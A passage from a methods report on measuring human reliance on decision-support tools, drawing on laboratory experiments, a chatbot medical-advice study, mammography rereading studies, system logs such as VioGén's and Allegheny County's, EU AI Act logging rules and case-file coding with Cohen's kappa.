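Two newer measures suit such choices and, unlike weight of advice, consider whether the participant or the tool was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which participants switched to the tool's answer, counting only cases in which their first answer was wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their first answer, counting only cases in which it was right and the tool was wrong. Someone who always follows the tool scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

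Take a participant who answers 100 yes-or-no questions with a tool that is right on 80 of them.

| First answer | Tool | Cases | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer every time |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer every time |

The next table applies six common measures to these answers and gives the number of reviewed experiments that used each one.

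| Measure | Calculation | Result | Experiments (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 79 of 100 | 79% | 16 |
| Over-reliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 13 of 20 | 65% | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 20 | 60% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 10 | 70% | 9 |
| Agreement with the tool | 85 of 100 | 85% | 8 |
| Switching after initial disagreement | 15 of 30 | 50% | 8 |

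A researcher could describe this person as relying on the tool far too much or as resisting its errors fairly well. Even "over-reliance" is measured in two ways within the review. The text defines it as accepting incorrect advice, which gives the 65% in the table. The formula in the appendix takes the number of right answers that the participant changed to wrong ones and divides it by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 3 out of 30, or 10%.

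Most of the gap comes from the ten cases where the participant and the tool made the same mistake. Relative self-reliance omits these cases because the tool did not change the answer. Omitting them makes sense for measuring influence, but at work a tool that confirms a mistake may stop someone from looking further.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a design appears to help or harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that showed participants similar examples. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples than with explanations that listed the important features of the case, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The confidence intervals for both differences were wide and nearly reached zero. If these differences are real, examples made people more willing to follow the tool,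 including when it was wrong.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations seem to have made participants follow advice more often in general, which improves the overall score whenever a tool is right more often than not.

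Asking participants how much they relied on the tool cannot replace these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Their counts therefore cover the more careful studies, and even in these, researchers have not settled on a common measure.

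### Medical questions and language models

Most of these experiments use a tool that gives one answer to a fixed question. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, so the user can leave out information before there is any output to accept or reject. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. The study tested three large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

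Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios also included details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered.

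The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants handled up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The conditions a participant named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

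The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 600 times for each model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
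| Participant chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the best course of action about as often as the control group. The rate across all participants was 43%, compared with 20% for guessing. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the model users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be.

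The middle rows of the table show where information was lost. Participants left some of it out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

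Participants then left out many of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their shorter lists were not much more accurate.

Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. In every scenario, each model's score on related medical exam questions was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

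Much more capable models have replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but do not know whether the people using them will do better too. Greater medical knowledge could do little to help users name conditions, because the old models working alone already named them in about 95% of cases. A model that asks better questions and ranks its suggestions more clearly might help more. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a frightening headache of their own might describe it more fully or less clearly.

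### Mammograms read twice

Mammography researchers can check laboratory results against clinical practice by having radiologists reread images they have already read for real patients. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) did this with nine experienced radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect*. Each radiologist read their own past cases mixed with a common set that was new to all nine, and both sets contained extra abnormal cases. The radiologists had performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), and their performance had varied less between individuals (P < 0.01). If radiologists perform worse in a laboratory than in the clinic, laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much a tool would help them.

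A later Australian study found a difference in the opposite direction. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers each reread 200 examinations from their own past work. Five reread them once in their clinic and once in a laboratory, with the women's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five reread them in a laboratory without the earlier mammograms.

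Soh and colleagues measured agreement with the original reports on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.72 for rereading in the clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory and 0.69 without earlier images. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement was 0.77. The ordinary inconsistency of expert readers could therefore account for most of the disagreement between test and clinic.

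Readers tended to perform better in the test than in the clinic, but the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten. Soh and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Gur's 2008 result because Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. That explanation is doubtful because Lehman and colleagues found that the software did not improve accuracy in practice.

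The choice of cases is another possible explanation. Each Australian set was meant to contain ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the same reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. A reader who normally catches more than half of such cancers would tend to improve on a second reading without a change in skill or effort.

A test that reproduces a group's average performance may still be poor at identifying the best readers. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the test results of 83 US radiologists with their clinical records. The correlation for sensitivity was 0.46 on sets with 15 cancers that were hard to detect, and close to zero on sets with 30 cancers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the radiologists ranked identically in both settings. A hospital that used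 such a test to decide which radiologists needed a tool's help could easily choose the wrong ones.

### Why people may behave differently at work

Participants in an experiment may take less care because their wrong answers do not send a healthy woman for a biopsy or a defendant to jail. Real consequences can also push decisions in a particular direction, as they did for the bail judges who faced elections, and that pressure is hard to recreate with paid volunteers. Soh and colleagues considered whether Australian screening standards, which set limits on how many women readers should recall, had made readers more reluctant to recall women in the clinic. If so, the researchers would have expected more false alarms in the test, where the limits did not apply, but specificity barely changed.

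Test sets also contain far more positive cases than normal work. About seven women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, whereas Soh and colleagues aimed for 20 cancers in each set of 200 examinations. Readers who expect to find cancer may search differently. Planting errors in a tool's output creates the same problem, because a participant who sees a wrong output every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than a call screener who has not noticed one for a month.

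Missing context is another possible cause, which is supported by Soh's study, where agreement was lower without earlier mammograms. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* notes that earlier images mostly reduce false alarms and have little effect on how many cancers readers find. But more context does not always help. The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms: radiologists less accurate in detecting breast cancer* (1996) describes an experiment in which ten radiologists read mammograms on two occasions five months apart. When they knew the patients' histories, they missed cancers and recommended unnecessary tests.

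Laboratory participants have no caseload either. Fatigue alone may matter less than expected, since Health Imaging describes a randomised UK study of 360 mammogram readers whose accuracy did not decline as the day went on. But a caseload also brings interruptions and competing duties. Nurses in the Quebec pilot neglected their printing for other work, which a volunteer with only one task on the screen never has to do.

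The room itself seems to make little difference. Soh's readers agreed with their original reports equally well in both places. In *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of 335 Australian radiologists, those who took test sets at workshops performed about as well overall as those who took them at work.

### Planted errors and rates of use

Laboratory experiments are best for showing how an error happens. Researchers can give the same case to two groups, make the tool's output wrong for one of them, and attribute the difference in their answers to that output. They can include a dangerous error without harming a patient, and repeat it often enough to see who catches it. An agency might wait years to find as many known errors in its own records. Bean and colleagues could find where the losses occurred in their conversations only because they knew the right answers and had kept every message.

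The size of an effect is harder to generalize from experiments to an office. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated tool. Most also measured single encounters, but people may treat a tool differently after months of seeing it succeed and fail. If explanations increase compliance among online volunteers, an agency has reason to check for the same effect among its caseworkers, but it cannot assume the effect will be as large.

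Experiments of this kind cannot show how often people would use a tool at work, because the researchers decide when the output appears. Staff in Leiden could leave the admission dashboard unopened, but participants in a two-stage experiment are always shown the output before they give their second answer. Bean and colleagues likewise required everyone in the three model groups to consult the model at least once per scenario, so their results do not show how many would have used a chatbot at home.

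## System logs and administrative records

Agencies and hospitals already hold a lot of evidence about how their staff use tools. System logs automatically record what a computer system displayed, what people opened, clicked or entered, and when. Administrative records, such as a county's database of screening decisions, hold the official result of each case. Both cover ordinary work over months or years, so they can show how often people consult a tool outside an experiment. But most of these records are designed for managing cases or billing, and they often lack the fields needed to study tool use.

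### What a log must hold

To follow an output from the screen to the decision, a researcher needs seven fields for each case.

| Field | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output as displayed | Which score, label or text was on the screen | Whether the person understood it |
| Tool version | Which model, questions and cut-offs produced the output | Whether staff knew that anything had changed |
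| Time shown | Whether the output came before the recorded decision | Whether the person had already made up their mind |
| Opened or not | That someone who never opened it did not read it there | Whether someone who opened it read it |
| Time to decision | That a very fast decision left no time to read the case | What the person did during a slow one |
| Final decision | Agreement or override | What the person would have decided without the output |
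| Reason for override | The reason the person was willing to enter | Any other reason, and why people agreed in the remaining cases |

The system has to save each output when it is displayed, because a later recalculation may give a different result. Allegheny County's call screeners saw some miscalculated scores until February 2019. Suppose a screener saw a score of 7 and closed the report, but the correct score was 15. A researcher who had only the corrected score would count this as an override, although the screener had followed the score shown.

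Timestamps are most useful when a log records more than one decision. In Douglas County, where the team reaches a decision before it sees the score, a log could store that first decision, the time the score appeared and the final decision. These records would resemble data from a two-stage laboratory experiment, but they would cover every referral and involve real families.

The recorded reasons for overrides need the most caution. Staff usually choose them from a short list after they have decided, and having to give a reason may itself discourage overrides. Staff also rarely have to record why they agreed with a tool, so an agency may collect thousands of explanations for overrides and none for agreement, which is far more common.

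### Open windows and active minutes

A log can show that a window was open for four minutes, but the person may have spent those minutes on the phone. To account for this, audit logs in electronic health records register clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Software uses these to calculate "active" time, which stops accumulating when the user has done nothing for a set number of seconds.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to study a tool that records the conversation between physician and patient and drafts the medical note. The study covered 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026. The 100 physicians who handled these visits could choose for each patient whether to use the tool. The record system stopped counting time after five seconds without activity and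 reported the totals by the hour.

Physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation during their shift when they used the tool (95% confidence interval 63.8 to 81.4), after adjustment for differences between patients and physicians. The adjustment was needed because physicians had used the tool more often for younger and less seriously ill patients. To check for remaining differences, Preiksaitis and colleagues looked at tasks the tool should not affect, such as entering orders, and found almost no change. Easier patients are therefore less likely to explain the whole reduction.

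A different problem is that the five-second limit leaves out most silent reading. The log counts nearly all the time a physician spends typing a note, but if she reads a draft for 40 seconds without scrolling or typing, it may count only five. Some of the measured saving could therefore be a shift from typing to reading. A longer limit would capture more reading, but also more minutes in which the physician had turned to a patient or left the room. Under any limit, the log is least reliable for silent reading, which matters most when a person is supposed to check a tool's work.

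The study also had to infer which physicians used the tool. It counted a visit as a use if the record system attributed any characters in the note to the AI, as it did in 18.2% of visits. Under this rule, a physician who kept one sentence counts the same as one who accepted the whole draft. The rule could also miss a physician who read the draft, found it useless and deleted it. Those cases would be especially informative about how people judge the tool. Hourly totals cannot show whether anyone read the draft before signing it.

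### VioGén and the 95% figure

The best-known agreement rate in policing comes from VioGén, a system Spanish police have used since 2007 to assess the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. The level determines what protection she receives, from occasional discreet checks to a guard on her home.

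Police officers can change the risk level that VioGén calculates, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, attributes the figure to Jorge Zurita Bayona. He later contributed to the Interior Ministry's book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018).

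Published accounts differ on what Zurita Bayona counted. Eticas first writes that the risk level remains unaltered 95% of the time, which is a share of assessments. On the next page it writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter it, which is a share of officers. AlgorithmWatch's wording matches the first version.

The difference between the two readings is large. Suppose 100 officers each complete 40 assessments. If every officer changes two of them, 95% of the 4,000 assessments stand, but no officer always accepts the result. If five officers change one assessment each and the rest change none, 95% of officers always accept the result, but 99.9% of assessments stand. The ministry would need to train all its officers in the first case, while in the second it might want to find out why 95 of them never use their power to change an assessment. A share of assessments is the more natural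 reading, since it is easiest to calculate from a database of cases, but the question is not settled.

Eticas concludes from the figure that officers are leaving decisions to the system, but a high agreement rate alone does not prove that the system influences them. Eticas also cites another researcher's suggestion that officers question the result less when their workload rises. Researchers could test this with logs by comparing how often officers change the result on busy and quiet days in the same police station.

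The 95% figure is also old. The ministry replaced the protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025. The 2019 version added a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the level automatically. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change. Officers may then have had less need to raise the level by hand in dangerous cases, so the agreement rate could have risen even if their trust in the system did not change.

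### What the 2025 rules allow officers to record

The current rules come from an instruction by Spain's state secretariat for security (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). It took effect on 30 June 2025, together with a new platform, VioGén-2. By then the system had produced more than 7.1 million assessments. According to the instruction, the system does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as it operates. The officer is responsible for the final assessment, whether or not the officer agrees with the formula's result.

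The instruction also abolished the lowest level, *no apreciado* ("not detected"), because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme. Officers can now raise the formula's level but not lower it. This protects women when an officer thinks the formula overstates the risk, but it makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. Suppose officers consider the level too low in 50 of 1,000 cases and too high in another 100. They can raise the 50 but must leave the 100 unchanged. The database would show 95% agreement, although the officers agreed with the formula in only 85% of cases.

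Officers could previously lower VioGén's risk ratings as well as raise them. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the tool rated a woman's risk as low and Civil Guard officers, without further inquiries, lowered it to *no apreciado* (not detected). In September 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately. A single agreement rate does not distinguish this kind of disagreement with the tool from an officer's decision to raise a woman's risk level to get her more protection. An agency that publishes an agreement rate should at least count increases and decreases separately.

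An officer can also change the result without overriding it. Under the 2025 instruction, officers fill in the initial form as often as necessary before they send the case to the court, within 72 hours. Only the last version goes into the case papers and becomes the consolidated assessment. The aim is to improve the answers, above all by replacing "not known" with a definite answer once officers have spoken to witnesses or relatives. But an officer who expected "high" and gets "medium" can reconsider a doubtful answer, run the formula again and accept the new result, which would appear in the consolidated record as agreement.

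Researchers could study this if they had every version of the form, with its time and the officer's name. They could then distinguish an answer changed after an interview with a neighbour from one changed 30 seconds after the officer saw the level. They would also need both the automatic level and the final one. The instruction requires the court report to include the answers and the assessment result, but it does not list the automatic level separately.

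Outsiders have had little access to any of this. The official in charge of VioGén declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It offered to audit the system confidentially and free of charge. The ministry welcomed the offer but did not accept it, so Eticas relied on published material and the experiences of abused women, lawyers and support organisations. It had no access to code or case data, so it could not recalculate the 95%. Eticas notes that most studies of VioGén are by people who helped develop it or have ties to the ministry or police.

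### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Polish job centres had an even higher agreement rate. From 2014 to 2019, they sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help each person could get. A clerk entered each person's answers into a form, and software calculated the profile. Clerks could change it, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the system using documents, official figures and interviews. It attributed the low rate of changes partly to lack of time, fear of how superiors would react to a change, and a belief that the computer's result was objective. Only the last concerns confidence in the tool. Because changing a profile takes longer, a busy clerk may accept one she thinks is wrong, and the database records her decision in the same way as that of a colleague who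 thinks the profile is right.

Like Spanish officers, the clerks could change the result without an override. They chose which of the form's answers best matched what a person had told them, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could choose a different answer. The override rate of under 1% is therefore good evidence that clerks rarely used the official procedure, but weaker evidence that they rarely affected the result.

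### Experienced and new staff in Allegheny County

An average for a whole agency can also hide differences between its workers. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, used Allegheny County's records to compare call screeners who started the job before the county introduced its risk score with those who started after. They excluded reports that the law or other rules required staff to investigate.

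The 76 screeners fell into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the score was introduced and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners had started later and handled at least 300 reports each. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Reports, December 2016 to December 2019 | 11,680 | 9,803 | 7,253 |
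| Average score shown | 13.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Senior screeners sent more reports for investigation at every score, but junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. A hypothetical example shows how these two findings differ. Seniors send 45% of reports scoring 5 for investigation and 65% of those scoring 18, while juniors send 25% and 60%. Seniors send more at both scores, but their rate rises by 20 percentage points and the juniors' rate rises by 35. A steeper rise means that the decision depends more on the score or on whatever the score reflects.

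The three groups saw similar scores, so the scores do not explain the difference. But supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and a score can miss that complexity. Cheng and Chouldechova therefore controlled for the number and ages of the people involved, the type of allegation, the month and the supervisor, and found that the senior screeners still investigated more. Their analysis also allowed for the tendency of one person's decisions to resemble each other, which is important when 11 people account for over 11,000 reports.

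Screeners investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children at almost every score. Cheng and Chouldechova attribute this gap to other characteristics of the reports and to errors in the scores shown, which affected the two groups differently. The raw rates alone would suggest that screeners treated the two groups differently, but the analysis with the same controls did not support that conclusion.

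Experience may make people less dependent on the tool, because senior screeners had learned to judge reports from the county's databases. But the juniors have no record from before the score existed, so nobody knows how they would have decided without it. The 11 seniors also stayed in a job that many others leave, and they may always have been more cautious. The records also don't show which group decided better. Cheng and Chouldechova say they lacked good data on later maltreatment and studied patterns in decisions, not their quality.

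As an agency's senior screeners retire and new ones replace them, the office's decisions could start to match the score more closely even though no individual has changed how they work. A manager who saw only the office's average might attribute the change to better training or a better tool.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

If a log records times, researchers can use them to check whether people could have reviewed the cases they decided. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Cigna's software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the company's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and its doctors then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

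At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it. The doctors could sign claims in batches, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim. A doctor who signed 50 claims in a minute might have spent 30 seconds on one of them, but that would leave an average of about 0.6 seconds for each of the others, which is also too short to open a file.

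Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process was a simple way to speed up payment for routine procedures by matching codes, and that it took place after treatment, so it did not prevent anyone from receiving care. This may be a fair argument that some claims need little review, such as one for a cheap test with the wrong code, but it does not make it more likely that doctors read the files. Reviewing claims after treatment also limits the harm without removing it, because patients can still receive bills they did not expect.

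Recorded times are much more informative when they are very short. In Allegheny County, a screener takes 25 to 35 minutes on average to handle a call and complete the report, but the score appears only after she has entered the details. A screener who spends half an hour on a report may have considered the score for ten minutes or only glanced at it. To tell which, the county would need to record when the score appeared and what she opened next. Returning to the family's history after seeing a surprising score would be better evidence of checking than the length of the call.

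### Unresolved warnings and approved actions

Newer tools comment on a person's work while it is in progress, so researchers can study a sequence of events instead of comparing one decision with one output. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language-model assistant that reads the clinician's notes during a visit. It returns a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to view the red ones. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, published a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

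One study tracked how often a visit ended with the last signal still red. The software also checked the notes of clinicians in a comparison group but hid the results from them. In the later part of the study, about 20% of visits ended in red when clinicians could see the signals, compared with about 40% when they could not. This difference shows that the signals influenced clinicians, which an agreement rate alone would not show.

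However, a signal can turn from red to green for more than one reason. If the assistant warns that a child's temperature is missing, the clinician may take the temperature or type in a plausible number. Leaving a warning unresolved can also be right when the assistant is mistaken. Independent physicians therefore rated a sample of visits for the study and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the warnings. The physicians also worked from written records, so they would not have detected an invented temperature, but their ratings are still much better evidence of improved care than the colour of the last signal.

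AI companies have similar data on coding agents, programs that write and run code and may ask the user for permission before each action. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Like the 95% for VioGén, this figure is hard to interpret alone, because most requests may be harmless or users may have stopped reading them.

Anthropic's logs are more useful when they follow people over time. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, so fewer manual approvals do not by themselves prove that supervision has weakened. But the logs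 would look much the same if experienced users gave the agent harder tasks, on which it went wrong more often. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know what the agent was doing when users stopped it and how many harmful actions nobody stopped.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Agencies have mostly been free to choose whether to keep any of these records. The EU's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many uses in policing, welfare and employment. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

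These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as deciding on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act sets detailed minimum logging requirements for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act describes the purpose of the logs and leaves what to record to suppliers and technical standards. A welfare agency could have a complete technical record of every score and still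 not know whether a caseworker opened the score, what she thought before seeing it, or why she disagreed with it. Her final decision may be in a different database that the tool's supplier never sees.

Six months is also shorter than the period that many tools' predictions cover. Douglas County's score predicts removal from home within two years. If an agency with a similar tool deleted its logs after the six-month minimum, researchers could find out after two years which children had entered care, but not what staff had seen on the screen.

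Some tools may not have to keep these logs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police assessments of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, a close match for VioGén. But the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, and Spain's instruction describes a fixed formula without machine learning. If VioGén falls outside the definition, the Interior Ministry will continue to decide which versions of the form to keep and who may see them.

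## Case-file review

In a case-file review, researchers read a sample of files (the documents and notes on individual cases) and answer the same questions about each one. They can then count how often staff mention a tool's output, give it as a reason or record evidence against it. The notes may also show what a caseworker thought of a family, which researchers can't learn from a log showing only that she opened a score and closed the report half an hour later.

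### Coding a sample of files

The researchers first define the decision. A child protection file can cover a dozen decisions by different people, so "how the agency handled the family" is too vague to code. "Whether to send the report of 3 March for investigation" is specific enough, and it also determines which pages count as evidence. Notes from a visit in April, for example, are excluded because the visit took place after the screener's decision in March.

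Researchers then draw separate random samples of overrides and agreements. If staff override a tool in 100 of 1,000 cases, a simple random sample of 100 files will contain only about ten overrides. Drawing 50 overrides and 50 agreements provides more overrides to study, but the researchers have to weight the results. Suppose the score appears in the notes for 40 of the 50 overrides and 10 of the 50 agreements. The score then appears in half of the sampled files but in only an estimated 26% of all cases, because agreements are nine times as common as overrides.

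A short coding form for studying a tool's use could have five questions.

| Question | What counts as yes | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output in the file? | The score, label or text appears anywhere, even on an automatic printout | Whether anyone read it |
| Does the decision-maker mention it? | A person refers to it in their own words | Whether it affected the decision |
| Does the decision-maker give it as a reason? | The note links it to the decision, as in "screened in because of the high score" | Whether the decision came first |
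| Does the file contain evidence against it? | A fact points the other way, such as a reliable grandmother in the home when the score is high | Whether the decision-maker weighed that fact |
| Does the action match it? | For example, an investigation follows a high score | Whether the action would have been the same without the output |

Two coders practise on files outside the sample and rewrite any instruction they interpret differently. They then code the sample separately. The researchers remove the later pages of each file so that neither coder knows what happened to the family afterwards. A coder who knows that a child was later injured may find warning signs in notes that seemed ordinary at the time.

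The coders will agree on some files by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own totals of yes and no answers but assigned them to files at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 files.

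| | Mentions the score | Gives the score as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 45 | 2 |
| Only coder A answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder B answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The coders agree on 90 files in both columns, but the agreement expected by chance differs. For mentions, each coder answers yes in half of the files, so they would agree by chance in 50% (25% both yes and 25% both no). For reasons, each answers yes in only 7%, so they would agree by chance in 87% (0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93). At least one coder found the score given as a reason in 12 files, and both did in only two of those. Reporting only the 90% would hide how unreliable the measure of reasons is.

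The coders then discuss their disagreements, and a third reader settles any that remain. The researchers should report the kappa from before this discussion, since afterwards every file has a single answer. Even a high kappa means only that the coders read the files the same way. If a caseworker wrote that she had considered a score she never opened, both coders will correctly record that she mentioned it.

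### Washington's risk ratings and the notes on the same families

A case file may contain two accounts of a family that don't match, even when the same person wrote both. In Washington State, caseworkers who investigated reports of maltreatment rated each family on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) and wrote notes describing what they had found. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compares the ratings with the notes.

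Saxena and colleagues used data from an earlier project whose researchers had examined 2,000 cases and turned the notes into numbers. Those researchers coded physical abuse to the head, face or neck, for example, from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death). Saxena and colleagues picked out the risk factors that appeared in both sources and looked for contradictions. WARM's overall scale runs from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). A rating of 3 or more led to an investigation with face-to-face interviews, while a lower one could mean only a check of past records and calls to people who knew the family.

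| Risk factor | Notes describe a risk, form has none | Notes describe no risk, form has moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
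| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The middle column gives percentages of the cases in which the notes describe the risk, and the right column gives percentages of the cases in which they do not. So when a caseworker wrote that a home was unsafe, the form contradicted her notes almost a third of the time.

These figures don't measure the form's accuracy, because nobody checked either account against the family's circumstances. Some contradictions have good explanations. In an example from Saxena and colleagues, a caseworker finds that a child was sexually abused and rates the risk as high. Her notes say there is no continuing danger, because the caregiver has acted to protect the child. A caseworker may also have written the notes later, when the risk had changed or she remembered it differently.

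The size of the gap is uncertain too. The paper counts a missed risk only if the form had "No Risk" in one passage, but treats any rating from 0 to 2 as a contradiction in another. If the researchers used the stricter rule, the middle column leaves out families the form rated low risk despite serious concerns in the notes. The paper also doesn't give the number of cases for each factor, so 25% of the files with medical evidence of sexual abuse could be very few cases.

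A reviewer should code the form and the notes separately, because someone who read only the ratings would miss much of the contrary evidence covered by the fourth question on the coding form. But the ratings are not independent of the notes. When Saxena and colleagues modelled the overall risk rating, a caregiver's cooperation with the agency, which caseworkers scored themselves, had the largest odds ratio of any factor, at 1.52. If a mother argues with her caseworker, the caseworker's bad impression of her may both lower her rating and make the notes more negative, and a reviewer could mistake this for two pieces of evidence.

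### What notes contain that scores do not

Members of the same research group later analysed notes from a child welfare agency in the American Midwest (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*). The 12,391 entries covered 462 families and were written by staff who were helping parents get their children back or keep them at home. Coding so many entries by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They gave the software starting words for each theme, such as "rent" and "job" for economic problems, and then read sample notes to interpret the 19 topics it produced.

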